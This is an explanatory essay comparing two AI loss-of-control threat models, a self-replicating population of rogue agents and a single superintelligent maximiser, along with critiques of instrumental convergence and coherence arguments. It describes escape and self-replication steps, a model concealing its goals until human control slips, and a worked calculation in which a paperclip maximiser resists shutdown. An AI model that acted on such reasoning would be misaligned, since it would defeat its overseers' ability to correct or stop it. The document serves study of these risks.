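# Rogue AI populations and the single superintelligent maximiser: two threat models compared

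## What the two threat models claim

A threat model is an account of how harm could come about, covering which systems would cause it, what they would have to be able to do, and in what order things would happen. The two threat models compared here describe how AI systems could become *rogue*, meaning that they act outside the control of any person or organisation. In the first, a *rogue population* of many AI agents, each roughly as capable as a person, keep themselves running, earn the money they need and multiply without human support. In the second, a single *superintelligent maximiser*, far more capable than any person, chooses whatever action it expects to yield the most of one fixed quantity.

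Researchers and governments classify both threat models as "loss of control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. According to the report, some experts think such scenarios are implausible, while others think even human extinction is plausible. They disagree partly about which capabilities future systems will have, and the two threat models require quite different capabilities.

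### Models, weights, harnesses and agents

A present-day AI system is built around a *model*, a program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as text. The model's *weights* are numbers that determine what it produces, and a large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly in response to examples, and nobody writes them by hand. After training, the weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the files on their own servers and sell access to these *closed models*. Others publish *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and they warn that the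 risks of releasing a model's weights are irreversible.

A model on its own only produces output. It needs software called a *harness* to use tools and act over many steps. *Agent Harness Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) counts everything around the model as harness, including prompts, tools, feedback loops and sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what a program can access). In a simple case, the harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model's output contains a command. The harness runs the command and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. The model and harness together make an *AI agent*, which Bengio and colleagues define as a system that can use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

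*Self-replication* means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Palisade, lists the parts an agent has to copy as the weights, the harness and the prompt, which holds the agent's written instructions. The weights matter most here because they determine whether a copy can run independently. An agent that reaches its model through a company's servers can copy its harness and prompt to any number of machines, but every copy stops when the company closes the account. Closing the account would not stop a copy that has its own weights.

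Words such as "goal" and "deception" describe behaviour here. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities relevant to loss of control only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about consciousness.

### The self-sustaining population

The population model grew out of an attempt by ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, to measure whether agents built from language models could acquire resources, create copies of themselves and adapt to novel challenges "in the wild". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), which reported the results in July of that year, called these abilities *autonomous replication and adaptation*, or ARA. The researchers thought that systems with ARA could have wide-reaching consequences that would be hard to anticipate. They gave their agents 12 tasks. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve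 self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) singles out two of these as steps towards self-replication: writing a new language-model agent, and writing a script that starts the agent again whenever its machine restarts. The agents tested in 2023 were far from capable of ARA.

Adaptation matters as much as replication. Computer worms have replicated for decades, but a conventional worm follows fixed instructions and stops spreading once defenders fix the vulnerability it uses. An agent that can adapt could look for another vulnerability, or for another source of income. Air and colleagues similarly argue that worms containing AI could find vulnerabilities in unfamiliar systems and change their methods as defenders respond.

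ARA is a capacity, so an agent could have it without ever having escaped. Air and colleagues separate capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries), and most tests measure only capability. The concept of ARA came before the "rogue replication" threat model, which Air and colleagues credit METR (2024) with introducing. Under this model, autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown are a distinct class of threat.

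Written out as a chain, the model has six steps.

1. **Leave human control.** A person might release an agent on purpose, a thief might take the weights, or an agent might copy its own weights off its developer's servers. With an open-weight model there is nothing to steal.
2. **Obtain computing power.** Large models need specialised chips. An agent has to rent them, which can mean passing a cloud company's identity checks, or break into machines that already have them.
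3. **Earn or steal upkeep.** Rented machines cost money every hour. Hijacked machines cost nothing, but the agent loses them when the owner notices.
4. **Copy.** The agent moves weights, harness and prompt to a new machine and gets the copy running, and the copy then has to be able to do the same.
5. **Survive removal.** Defenders will shut down some copies. The population lasts only if new ones appear at least as fast, a growth condition that depends on costs and on how hard defenders look.
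6. **Do harm in aggregate.** No single member has to be capable of a catastrophe. The damage is the sum of what thousands or millions of them do.

Existing tests closely follow most of the steps in this chain. *RepliBench*, a suite of 86 tasks for language-model agents, covers obtaining resources, getting model weights out, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. None of these four domains concerns harm. That gap is as much a weakness of the threat model as of the tests. A population could complete the first five steps and be only an expensive nuisance, like a botnet, so the case for catastrophe depends on the sixth step, which is also the vaguest.

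The chain doesn't require any agent to be smarter than a capable person, or the agents to share a plan. It works equally well whether an agent is following a criminal's instructions or acting against its developer's wishes.

### The single maximiser

The maximiser is the older of the two threat models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom then imagines a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, because a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists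 every attempt to alter its goal.

Bostrom uses the paperclip example in a passage on why artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. Just before it, he describes a superintelligence that serves humanity and has no desire to revolt. On this view, high intelligence does not bring any particular goal with it, and a system's goals depend on what its builders put in. A mistake at that stage could be permanent, since the first superintelligence might have no rival able to stop it. Bostrom still thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could help against other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

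In the threat model based on this story, a system acquires a fixed goal, conceals it while still weak, becomes far more capable than people, takes the resources it needs, and resists correction. The 2003 essay includes some of these steps, and later writers added the others.

The account of how a system gets its goal has changed the most. Bostrom wrote of programmers who specify a top goal. Today's developers train models, and any goal a model ends up with comes from that training, not from a written specification. Bengio and colleagues give a small example of how this goes wrong. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had learned a different goal from the intended one, but its behaviour had fitted both until the coin moved. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.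 It explains how a system could end up with the wrong goal, but it does not show that the goal would be fixed or that there would be only one.

Bostrom thought that AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years. The speed matters to the threat model because a slow transition would give people time to notice a bad goal and rivals time to catch up.

The 2003 essay does not include a concealment stage, and its system is already powerful when the trouble starts. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that does include one. A company trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, with human evaluators scoring the results. Alex gains accurate information about its own training and the evaluators' psychology. Good behaviour earns high scores, so Alex behaves well while humans are in control and seeks power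 when their control slips. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this pattern a *treacherous turn*, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims during training and reveals different priorities once it is capable enough. If concealment works, observers learn little from a long record of good behaviour, but if it fails, developers may catch the problem while they can still retrain the system. Much of the disagreement about this threat model is therefore about the concealment stage.

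The claim that a system with almost any goal would take resources rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that most final goals give reason to seek survival, resources and freedom from interference. Bostrom argued that a system would also resist having its goal changed. If a system whose top goal is X changed itself to want Y instead, X would become less likely, so the change would be a mistake by the system's present standards. He used this argument as reassurance that a superintelligence which starts out friendly will stay friendly, but it also implies that the paperclip machine could not be persuaded to change its goal. He limited the argument to systems with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, which he doubted that humans have. Whether trained models have them is an open empirical question.

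### How complete the loss of control would be

According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the foundational literature on AI safety treated loss of control as a threshold event, in which people either keep control of a sufficiently capable system or lose it. The maximiser fits that description by definition, because if the scenario runs to its end, nobody is left who could correct the system.

Newer work distinguishes degrees of loss of control. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separates *bounded* loss of control, where the damage is severe and containment is difficult but possible, from *strict* loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response plan on a similar distinction, between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain. A rogue population fits most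 naturally in the category where control can be regained. As Air and colleagues point out, defenders cannot contain such agents at a single point and must disable every copy, but each copy runs on a physical machine that somebody can switch off. This gets harder as the number of copies grows, and at some size it might become impossible in practice.

### Number, ability and unity of goal

Official definitions tend to mix features of the two threat models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification in one sentence as possible sources of loss of control. The two models differ on three variables: how many agents there are, how able each one is, and how far everything they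 do serves a single goal. The population model assumes many agents of ordinary ability with no common goal, while the maximiser model assumes one agent of overwhelming ability whose every action serves the same goal. Other combinations of these values are also possible.

Cotra's scenario does not fit this pattern. After training, the company deploys many copies of Alex to automate research. The copies are as numerous as a population and, if they kept the goals training gave them, as unified as a single maximiser. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, has described a different mixture, which *Threat Model Literature Review* also covers. Society comes to depend on many AI systems that seek influence, one of them does something catastrophic during a period of heightened vulnerability, and the shock sets off failures in the others. These systems are numerous and capable, and they do not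 need to agree with one another for the disaster to happen. The agent that went to the coin's old location had a unified goal but almost no ability, and it was harmless.

Copies of one model may still have conflicting goals, even when they are given the same instruction. If two identical agents are told to "keep yourself running", each needs a server for itself, so they compete if only one is available. Two identical agents told to make paperclips do not have this conflict, because either one's success counts equally for both. They might still get in each other's way. Bengio and colleagues use *miscoordination* for the case in which agents share a goal but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. To act as a *collective*, pooling information and effort, agents need a goal for which any one agent's success counts for all of them, and also some means of communicating and dividing the work.

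Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might run on an ensemble of networked computers, so counting machines does not settle how many agents there are. He denied that a corporation or the scientific community is a superintelligence, partly because neither is integrated enough to count as one intellect. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. By that test, a million agents might be better described as one system if they share information quickly enough, but they remain a population if they rarely communicate, however similar they are.

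The values can also change over time. Bostrom noted that, hardware aside, an extra copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing, so such minds could soon exist in great numbers. He added that it might instead be more efficient to concentrate the hardware in a single intellect. A population whose members kept improving themselves could move towards the maximiser's end of the scale. A maximiser that could not get enough hardware in one place would have a reason to spread by copying itself.

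## The theoretical case for a single maximiser, and its critics

The case for expecting a superintelligent maximiser is mostly theoretical. It starts from general claims about how capable agents choose and ends with people losing control for good, so a great deal depends on the steps in between. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the most careful statements of those steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the argument and lays it out as six claims about the years up to 2070:

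1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are both powerful and agentic, meaning that they plan and act towards objectives.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Building an *aligned* system, one with the goals people want it to have, is much harder than building a misaligned system that still looks attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways.
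5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Nothing in this list requires a single system. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith allows that people could lose power either because such agents are capable enough or because enough of these failures occur. The maximiser model adds the claims that the dangerous system pursues one goal without limit and gets far enough ahead of everyone else to act alone.

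### Expected utility and the off switch

Decision theorists describe a maximiser with a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The agent then picks the option with the highest *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

$$EU(X)=\sum_{o} p(o \mid X)\,u(o)$$

Here $p(o \mid X)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent chooses option $X$, and $u(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

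Suppose an agent runs a factory that makes 1,000 paperclips a day. It values each paperclip at one unit of utility and values nothing else. One morning its operators announce that they will switch it off that evening. If the agent cooperates, it makes 1,000 more paperclips. It could instead try to disable the switch, with a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, it runs for ten more days and makes 10,000 paperclips, but if it fails, the operators switch it off at once and it makes none.

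$$EU(\text{cooperate})=1\times 1{,}000=1{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{resist})=0.2\times 10{,}000+0.8\times 0=2{,}000$$

The agent resists shutdown even though it will probably fail and its utility function contains nothing about survival. It tries to stay on only because it can't make paperclips when it is off.

The result does depend on the numbers. If the chance of success were below 10%, the same agent with the same goal would cooperate, so good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence about what a stronger one would do. The goal matters too. An agent that wanted exactly 1,000 paperclips, and got nothing from any beyond that, would value resistance at only 200 and would let the operators switch it off. So would an agent that cared only about today's output. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes both exceptions: a maximiser has little reason to take over the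 world if its goal is easy to satisfy or concerns only the near future. (A capped goal is less safe than it looks, though. An agent that is only 99% sure it has made its 1,000 paperclips can still raise its expected utility by acquiring the means to check.)

### Basic drives and instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) generalised this reasoning from one goal to nearly all goals. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Goal-seeking systems would model their own operation, improve themselves, clarify their goals and represent those goals as utility functions. They would also have drives to avoid harm, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. He also discussed some exceptional systems that would want to change their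 own utility functions.

According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a system can guard against destruction by replicating itself or by creating other agents that promote its goals, and it gets the most protection if it spreads them out. While a maximiser was doing this, outside observers could have trouble distinguishing it from a rogue population.

Omohundro's drives are examples of instrumental convergence, a term Bostrom gave its standard definition in 2012. He wrote that some instrumental values would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, gaining resources, information and greater cognitive ability,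 and keeping options open. Most of these are forms of power in a broad sense. Bostrom combined this with his *orthogonality thesis*, the view that high intelligence brings no particular goal with it. If both claims hold, observers can predict that a superintelligence will try to survive and gather resources even if they don't know its final goals.

Thorstad thinks this definition conflates the claim that power helps with most goals, which few people would deny, with the claim that agents will pursue power. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe also requires agents to pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower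 humanity.

An agent that wants only paperclips has no competing values, so the bank example doesn't apply to it. Thorstad's argument does give reason to doubt that developers would ever produce and deploy such an agent. He accepts that goal misgeneralisation happens, but argues that no example so far comes close to the degree of misalignment the maximiser argument needs, and that many involve very simple systems.

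Thorstad also considers a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people tell a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials sooner. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the old worry that a machine would take instructions literally, unable to tell what people meant, fits language models badly. The refusal is much weaker evidence about motives, because a system like Alex, the model in Ajeya Cotra's scenario that behaves well until human control slips, would have given the same answer.

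### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally for instrumental convergence, and several researchers have since tried to formalise it mathematically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made an early attempt in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which models an agent that allocates resources among separate regions. The most influential result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019).

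Their setting is a *Markov decision process*, a simplified world with a finite list of states, actions that move the agent from state to state, and a reward attached to each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. A discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, so an agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 is very patient. Turner and colleagues suppose that nobody knows which rewards the agent will have. They then define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there on average, across the rewards it might have:

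$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects when it starts from state $s$ under the reward function $R$. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent had no control over where it started, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

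Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, with an average reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to settle in gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3, so having more options gives it more power.

The theorem about behaviour rests on counting. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of four states: off, or one of three others in which it is still running. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, a patient agent does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will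 therefore avoid shutdown under most rearrangements. In their example of the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal for the player to avoid dying immediately, including reward functions that look nothing like the game's score.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent's policy is optimal, which learned policies in complicated worlds rarely are.
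- Shutdown is a dead end, a single state that the agent can never leave.
- For the shutdown result, the agent cares about its long-run average reward, so short-term gains count for nothing.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, which is the step that matters most for the threat model. They also write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower other agents.

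Thorstad objects to the counting argument by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through forever but never leave. Dreamland now offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Perhaps adding Dreamland is an easy safety measure, in which case the danger was never very robust. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would regard all of Dreamland as another way of being off. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, which would make the number of states a poor guide to what an agent would value.

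The assumption that all reward functions count equally looks like the weakest point. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and they discard systems that behave badly in testing. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their theorem does show that a system can avoid shutdown without malice or a built-in survival instinct. But it does not show how likely a trained system is to have goals that favour avoiding shutdown, because that depends on training.

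Tarsney reworks the problem with weaker assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings, but still assumes that it maximises expected utility. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. He shows that several precise forms of this idea are convergent goals, but also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of situations.

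A case with three outcomes shows why. An agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving a 1/2 chance of each of the others, or raise one outcome's chance to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. It assigns a utility of 1 to each outcome it likes and 0 to the rest. If it likes two outcomes, ruling out the third gives an expected utility of 1, while the alternative gives 4/5. If it likes only one, ruling out another outcome gives 1/2, while raising the chance of its favourite gives 3/5. Which option gives the agent more power therefore depends on what it wants, so predictions made without knowing its goals fail.

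An important exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. A maximiser can do no better than this, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, and relatively little about agents in a world with many competing centres of power, where seeking it is risky and has other drawbacks. The theory therefore applies better to a system already close to dominance than to the agents in the population model, each of which is one among many.

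### Money pumps and coherence

All of this assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, but no developer writes a utility function into a language model. The traditional reason for expecting such an agent anyway is that agents whose preferences don't fit a utility function can make choices that leave them worse off, which a capable agent would avoid.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job candidate choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige is worth a slightly lower salary. But he prefers C to A, because that difference in pay is large, so his preferences form a cycle. Starting from A, he pays the dean $20 to swap to C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a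 third $20 to swap B for A. He now has his original contract back but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

A candidate who saw all three trades coming would refuse one of them. Gustafsson has a version that works even on a candidate with foresight. The candidate holds A, and the dean first offers to end the trading and let him keep it for a small payment. If he declines, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if he declines that too, the dean will offer C. The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and paying to keep A. He prefers A to B by more than the small payment, so he pays for something he already had.

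Cycles are only one way to depart from expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z. *Independence* requires that mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not reverse the agent's preference between them. *Continuity* requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Gustafsson thinks compelling money pumps support the first three axioms, but only something close to a money pump supports continuity.

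AI safety writers have often cited "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that does not maximise expected utility will pursue strategies that are plainly worse by its own standards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about which preferences fit a utility function, not about exploitation. Money-pump arguments do concern exploitation, but they are arguments that rest on substantive assumptions, one of which Thornley thinks is false.

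Thornley challenges the assumption of completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. For many people the extra dollar would change nothing, because the two things are hard to compare. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with even one such gap has no utility function.

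An agent with gaps in its preferences seems open to exploitation. It could swap an egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for an egg alone, with no objection to either trade, and lose a dollar for nothing. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the agent then keeps the album. This policy protects it from every money pump aimed at completeness, and if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, it never has to act against a preference.

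Gustafsson's defence of coherence relies on the principle that only the options still open to an agent should affect its choice. Thornley's policy violates this principle because it also considers past options. Gustafsson argues that agents who avoid exploitation by sticking to a plan run into other problems. But his arguments are about what rationality requires, and developers could train a system to follow Thornley's policy whether or not that policy is rational.

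Other defenders object that Thornley is disputing a label, since the theorems are real and do describe a kind of coherence. They may be right about the label, but the argument for AI risk needs the stronger claim that Thornley denies. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a more practical answer, which is that people may do well to treat a machine as consistent if its inconsistencies are too subtle for them to find.

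Another argument is that inconsistent systems waste resources, so training, competition or the systems themselves might remove the inconsistencies over time. Grace agrees that some such pressure exists but doubts that it leads to any particular outcome. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences still form a cycle.

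Thornley's objection removes the guarantee that intelligence alone will turn any system into a maximiser, but it doesn't rule out the danger. An agent with gaps in its preferences can still strictly prefer 10,000 paperclips to none, and that preference was enough to make it resist the off switch. Whether models become more coherent as they improve is therefore an empirical question.

### Why one system has to pull ahead

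A misaligned goal does little damage in a system that others can stop. The maximiser model therefore needs what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all others. An agent with strong rivals is unlikely to resist shutdown successfully, so it does better to cooperate. Rivals with different goals also threaten one another, since two maximisers cannot both turn the same matter into their preferred product. Some writers expect this to produce early warnings, because a system that foresees a stronger rival may attempt a takeover too soon and fail in public.

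AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* describes two routes by which AI systems could take control. In the first, a superhuman system destroys humanity quickly, either because it is already capable enough or because it becomes so through an *intelligence explosion*, a cycle in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next. Only this route gives any reason to expect a single winner. In the second, AI systems gradually come to control the future because their greater intelligence helps them accumulate wealth and influence.

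The size of a leading project's advantage depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose capability is a single quantity, which is a big simplification, and that it doubles every four months for every developer. A project with a three-month lead is then about 1.7 times as capable as its nearest rival, and the ratio stays at 1.7 however long the race goes on. If capability doubled every week, a three-month lead would be 13 doublings, a ratio of about 8,000. If each improvement also shortened the wait for the next, the ratio would keep growing until the leader reached some physical limit. So self-improvement does not create a decisive advantage if it leaves the pace of progress roughly unchanged.

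Grace doubts that even a real lead over individual people would be enough. A genius in the Stone Age struggled to fetch water, while an average person today can order drinks from across an ocean. Most human power comes from shared knowledge, tools and coordination, to which any one mind adds only a little. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. On this view, a system somewhat smarter than any person probably would not out-invent a whole society, whose members would also be using AI tools.

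The low cost of copying AI models weakens this objection. A developer with enough hardware could run a model as a hundred thousand workers who share what they learn, which begins to look like a society. But then it is a collective that pulls ahead, and the case for a single maximiser also depends on the claim that its members stay loyal to one goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the starkest recent statement of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if any group builds superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that training gives developers no reliable control over what a system ends up wanting, so a superintelligence would have strange goals that human survival does not serve. They also think it would be able to achieve those goals. They call for an international halt to efforts to build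 superintelligence.

Their case depends less than Bostrom's on formal coherence and on one project's lead over another. If every superintelligence had goals like these, it would matter little to people which one won. The case depends mostly on the claims that training misses its target by a lot and that a superintelligence could beat all of humanity. Thorstad disputes how far training would miss, and Grace disputes how much one mind could do, so critics had already raised much of the disagreement with the book in response to older versions of the argument.

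### Degrees of goal-directedness, bounded services and specialisation

Grace's objection to the word "goal-directed" applies to nearly every version of the argument. A full utility maximiser evaluates everything by one standard and takes every opportunity that scores well. No physical system can do that, because the computation is intractable. Real systems lie on something like a spectrum. At one end is a thermostat, and further along is a thermostat that also controls the windows. Much further along is a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research and building a mining empire. Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without being true maximisers *pseudo-agents*, and she thinks a useful one could be only weakly goal-directed. For example, a large collection of simple rules could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make it tidier.

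Buyers might well prefer less goal-directed systems. Employers often favour staff who follow the rules over staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and a system that grabbed every opportunity would be hard to use safely. Grace concedes that buyers also have incentives to choose more goal-directed systems, which leave their users with less planning to do. Nobody knows how much goal-directedness a catastrophe would require, or how strong the market incentives for it are. Her argument weakens the claim that capable systems will generally be maximisers. It has less force against the claim that somebody will eventually build one, and the single-maximiser model requires only one, provided it also gets ahead of everything else.

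Eric Drexler developed a fuller alternative, *comprehensive AI services*, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described many systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating text or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own progress without any one agent rewriting itself. People could have superhuman ability available in every field without any single system having all of those abilities or long-term goals of its own.

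Developers have since put much effort into agents that carry out long tasks, which is some evidence against Drexler's picture as a forecast. Grace gives reasons why agents might prevail. Training might produce them even if nobody wants them, and an agent that knows the final aim can, unlike a set of separate tools, fit each step to it. But she suspects that the gap between an agent and a person with good tools could be small for large, one-off tasks such as advanced science. Drexler's picture is also still relevant to defence, because a would-be maximiser would need an advantage over people equipped with powerful AI services.

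Critics also expect AI systems to specialise, as people do. To take over the world, a system would have to be close to the best at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and running large organisations. No human excels at all of these, because learning one takes time away from the others. If AI systems divide labour in the same way, a general model would face a stronger specialist in each field.

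The comparison with humans is imperfect because a person has one lifetime in which to practise, while a developer can train one model on every field at once. General-purpose models have also tended to improve at many kinds of task together. The leading system could train specialists of its own, or take over other people's. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the size of the lead, since specialisation makes dominance harder when rivals are about equally advanced but offers little protection against a system that is years ahead.

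### The capabilities the argument requires

A strong, persistent preference for its own goal, combined with indifference to people's interests, is enough for the argument to apply to a system, even if the system is not a perfect utility maximiser. The system would also need the abilities in the table, where "essential" means that the single-maximiser scenario fails without that ability.

| Capability | What it is for | Essential? |
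|---|---|---|
| Planning over long periods towards a large-scale goal | Gives survival and resources a lasting use | Yes |
| Understanding its own situation | Tells it that people can retrain it or switch it off, and when resistance would work | Yes |
| Overcoming people who have AI tools of their own | Turns an attempt at takeover into a success | Yes |
| A decisive lead over other AI systems | Prevents rivals from stopping it or sharing control | Yes for a single maximiser, though Carlsmith's broader argument works without it |
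| Securing electricity, chips and repairs without willing human help | Makes the takeover permanent | Yes, by the end |
| Concealing its goal | Gets it through the period when people could still stop it | Only if there is such a period |
| Rapid self-improvement | Produces the lead | No, since developers could produce it by training a far stronger system |
| Copying itself | Adds labour and protects against loss | No |

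## The theoretical case for a dangerous population of ordinary agents

No member of a rogue population needs a decisive strategic advantage. Each agent might be roughly as capable as a competent person with a laptop, and few such people are a threat to civilisation. The case for worrying about a large group of these agents rests on how software differs from people. A person takes about two decades to raise and educate, while a trained model can start work as soon as somebody copies its files. The copies can work in parallel at all hours, and an agent with a spare copy elsewhere survives the loss of any one machine.

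These differences mean that nobody can count on there being only a few agents with bad goals, or with goals that just leave out people's interests. The differences don't make the goals themselves any worse.

### Several hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could be dangerous because of their numbers. He assumes only that an AI system can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and he estimates how many such systems there could be. Earlier writers had imagined a superintelligence that invents new weapons or manipulates whoever it talks to.

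His estimate relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. He adapts figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, for a human-level model that arrives around 2036. Training takes $10^{30}$ operations, and running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second, so the computation that went into training would run a single copy for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}}=10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

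The computing power used to train the first human-level AI could also run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could do research that makes each copy cheaper to run, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

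The estimate is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. If a human-level agent needed $10^{16}$ operations a second, the same computation would support only three million copies for a year. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher figure than his, though at a later date.

A bigger problem for the population model is that an escaped agent owns no hardware. If one chip performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, enough for ten copies, then 300 million copies need 30 million chips. A developer that trained the model in a year on such chips has that many by assumption, but an escaped agent would have to get them through rentals and break-ins. Karnofsky's number therefore applies directly to deployed agents that turn against the people who deployed them, and only indirectly to agents that have escaped.

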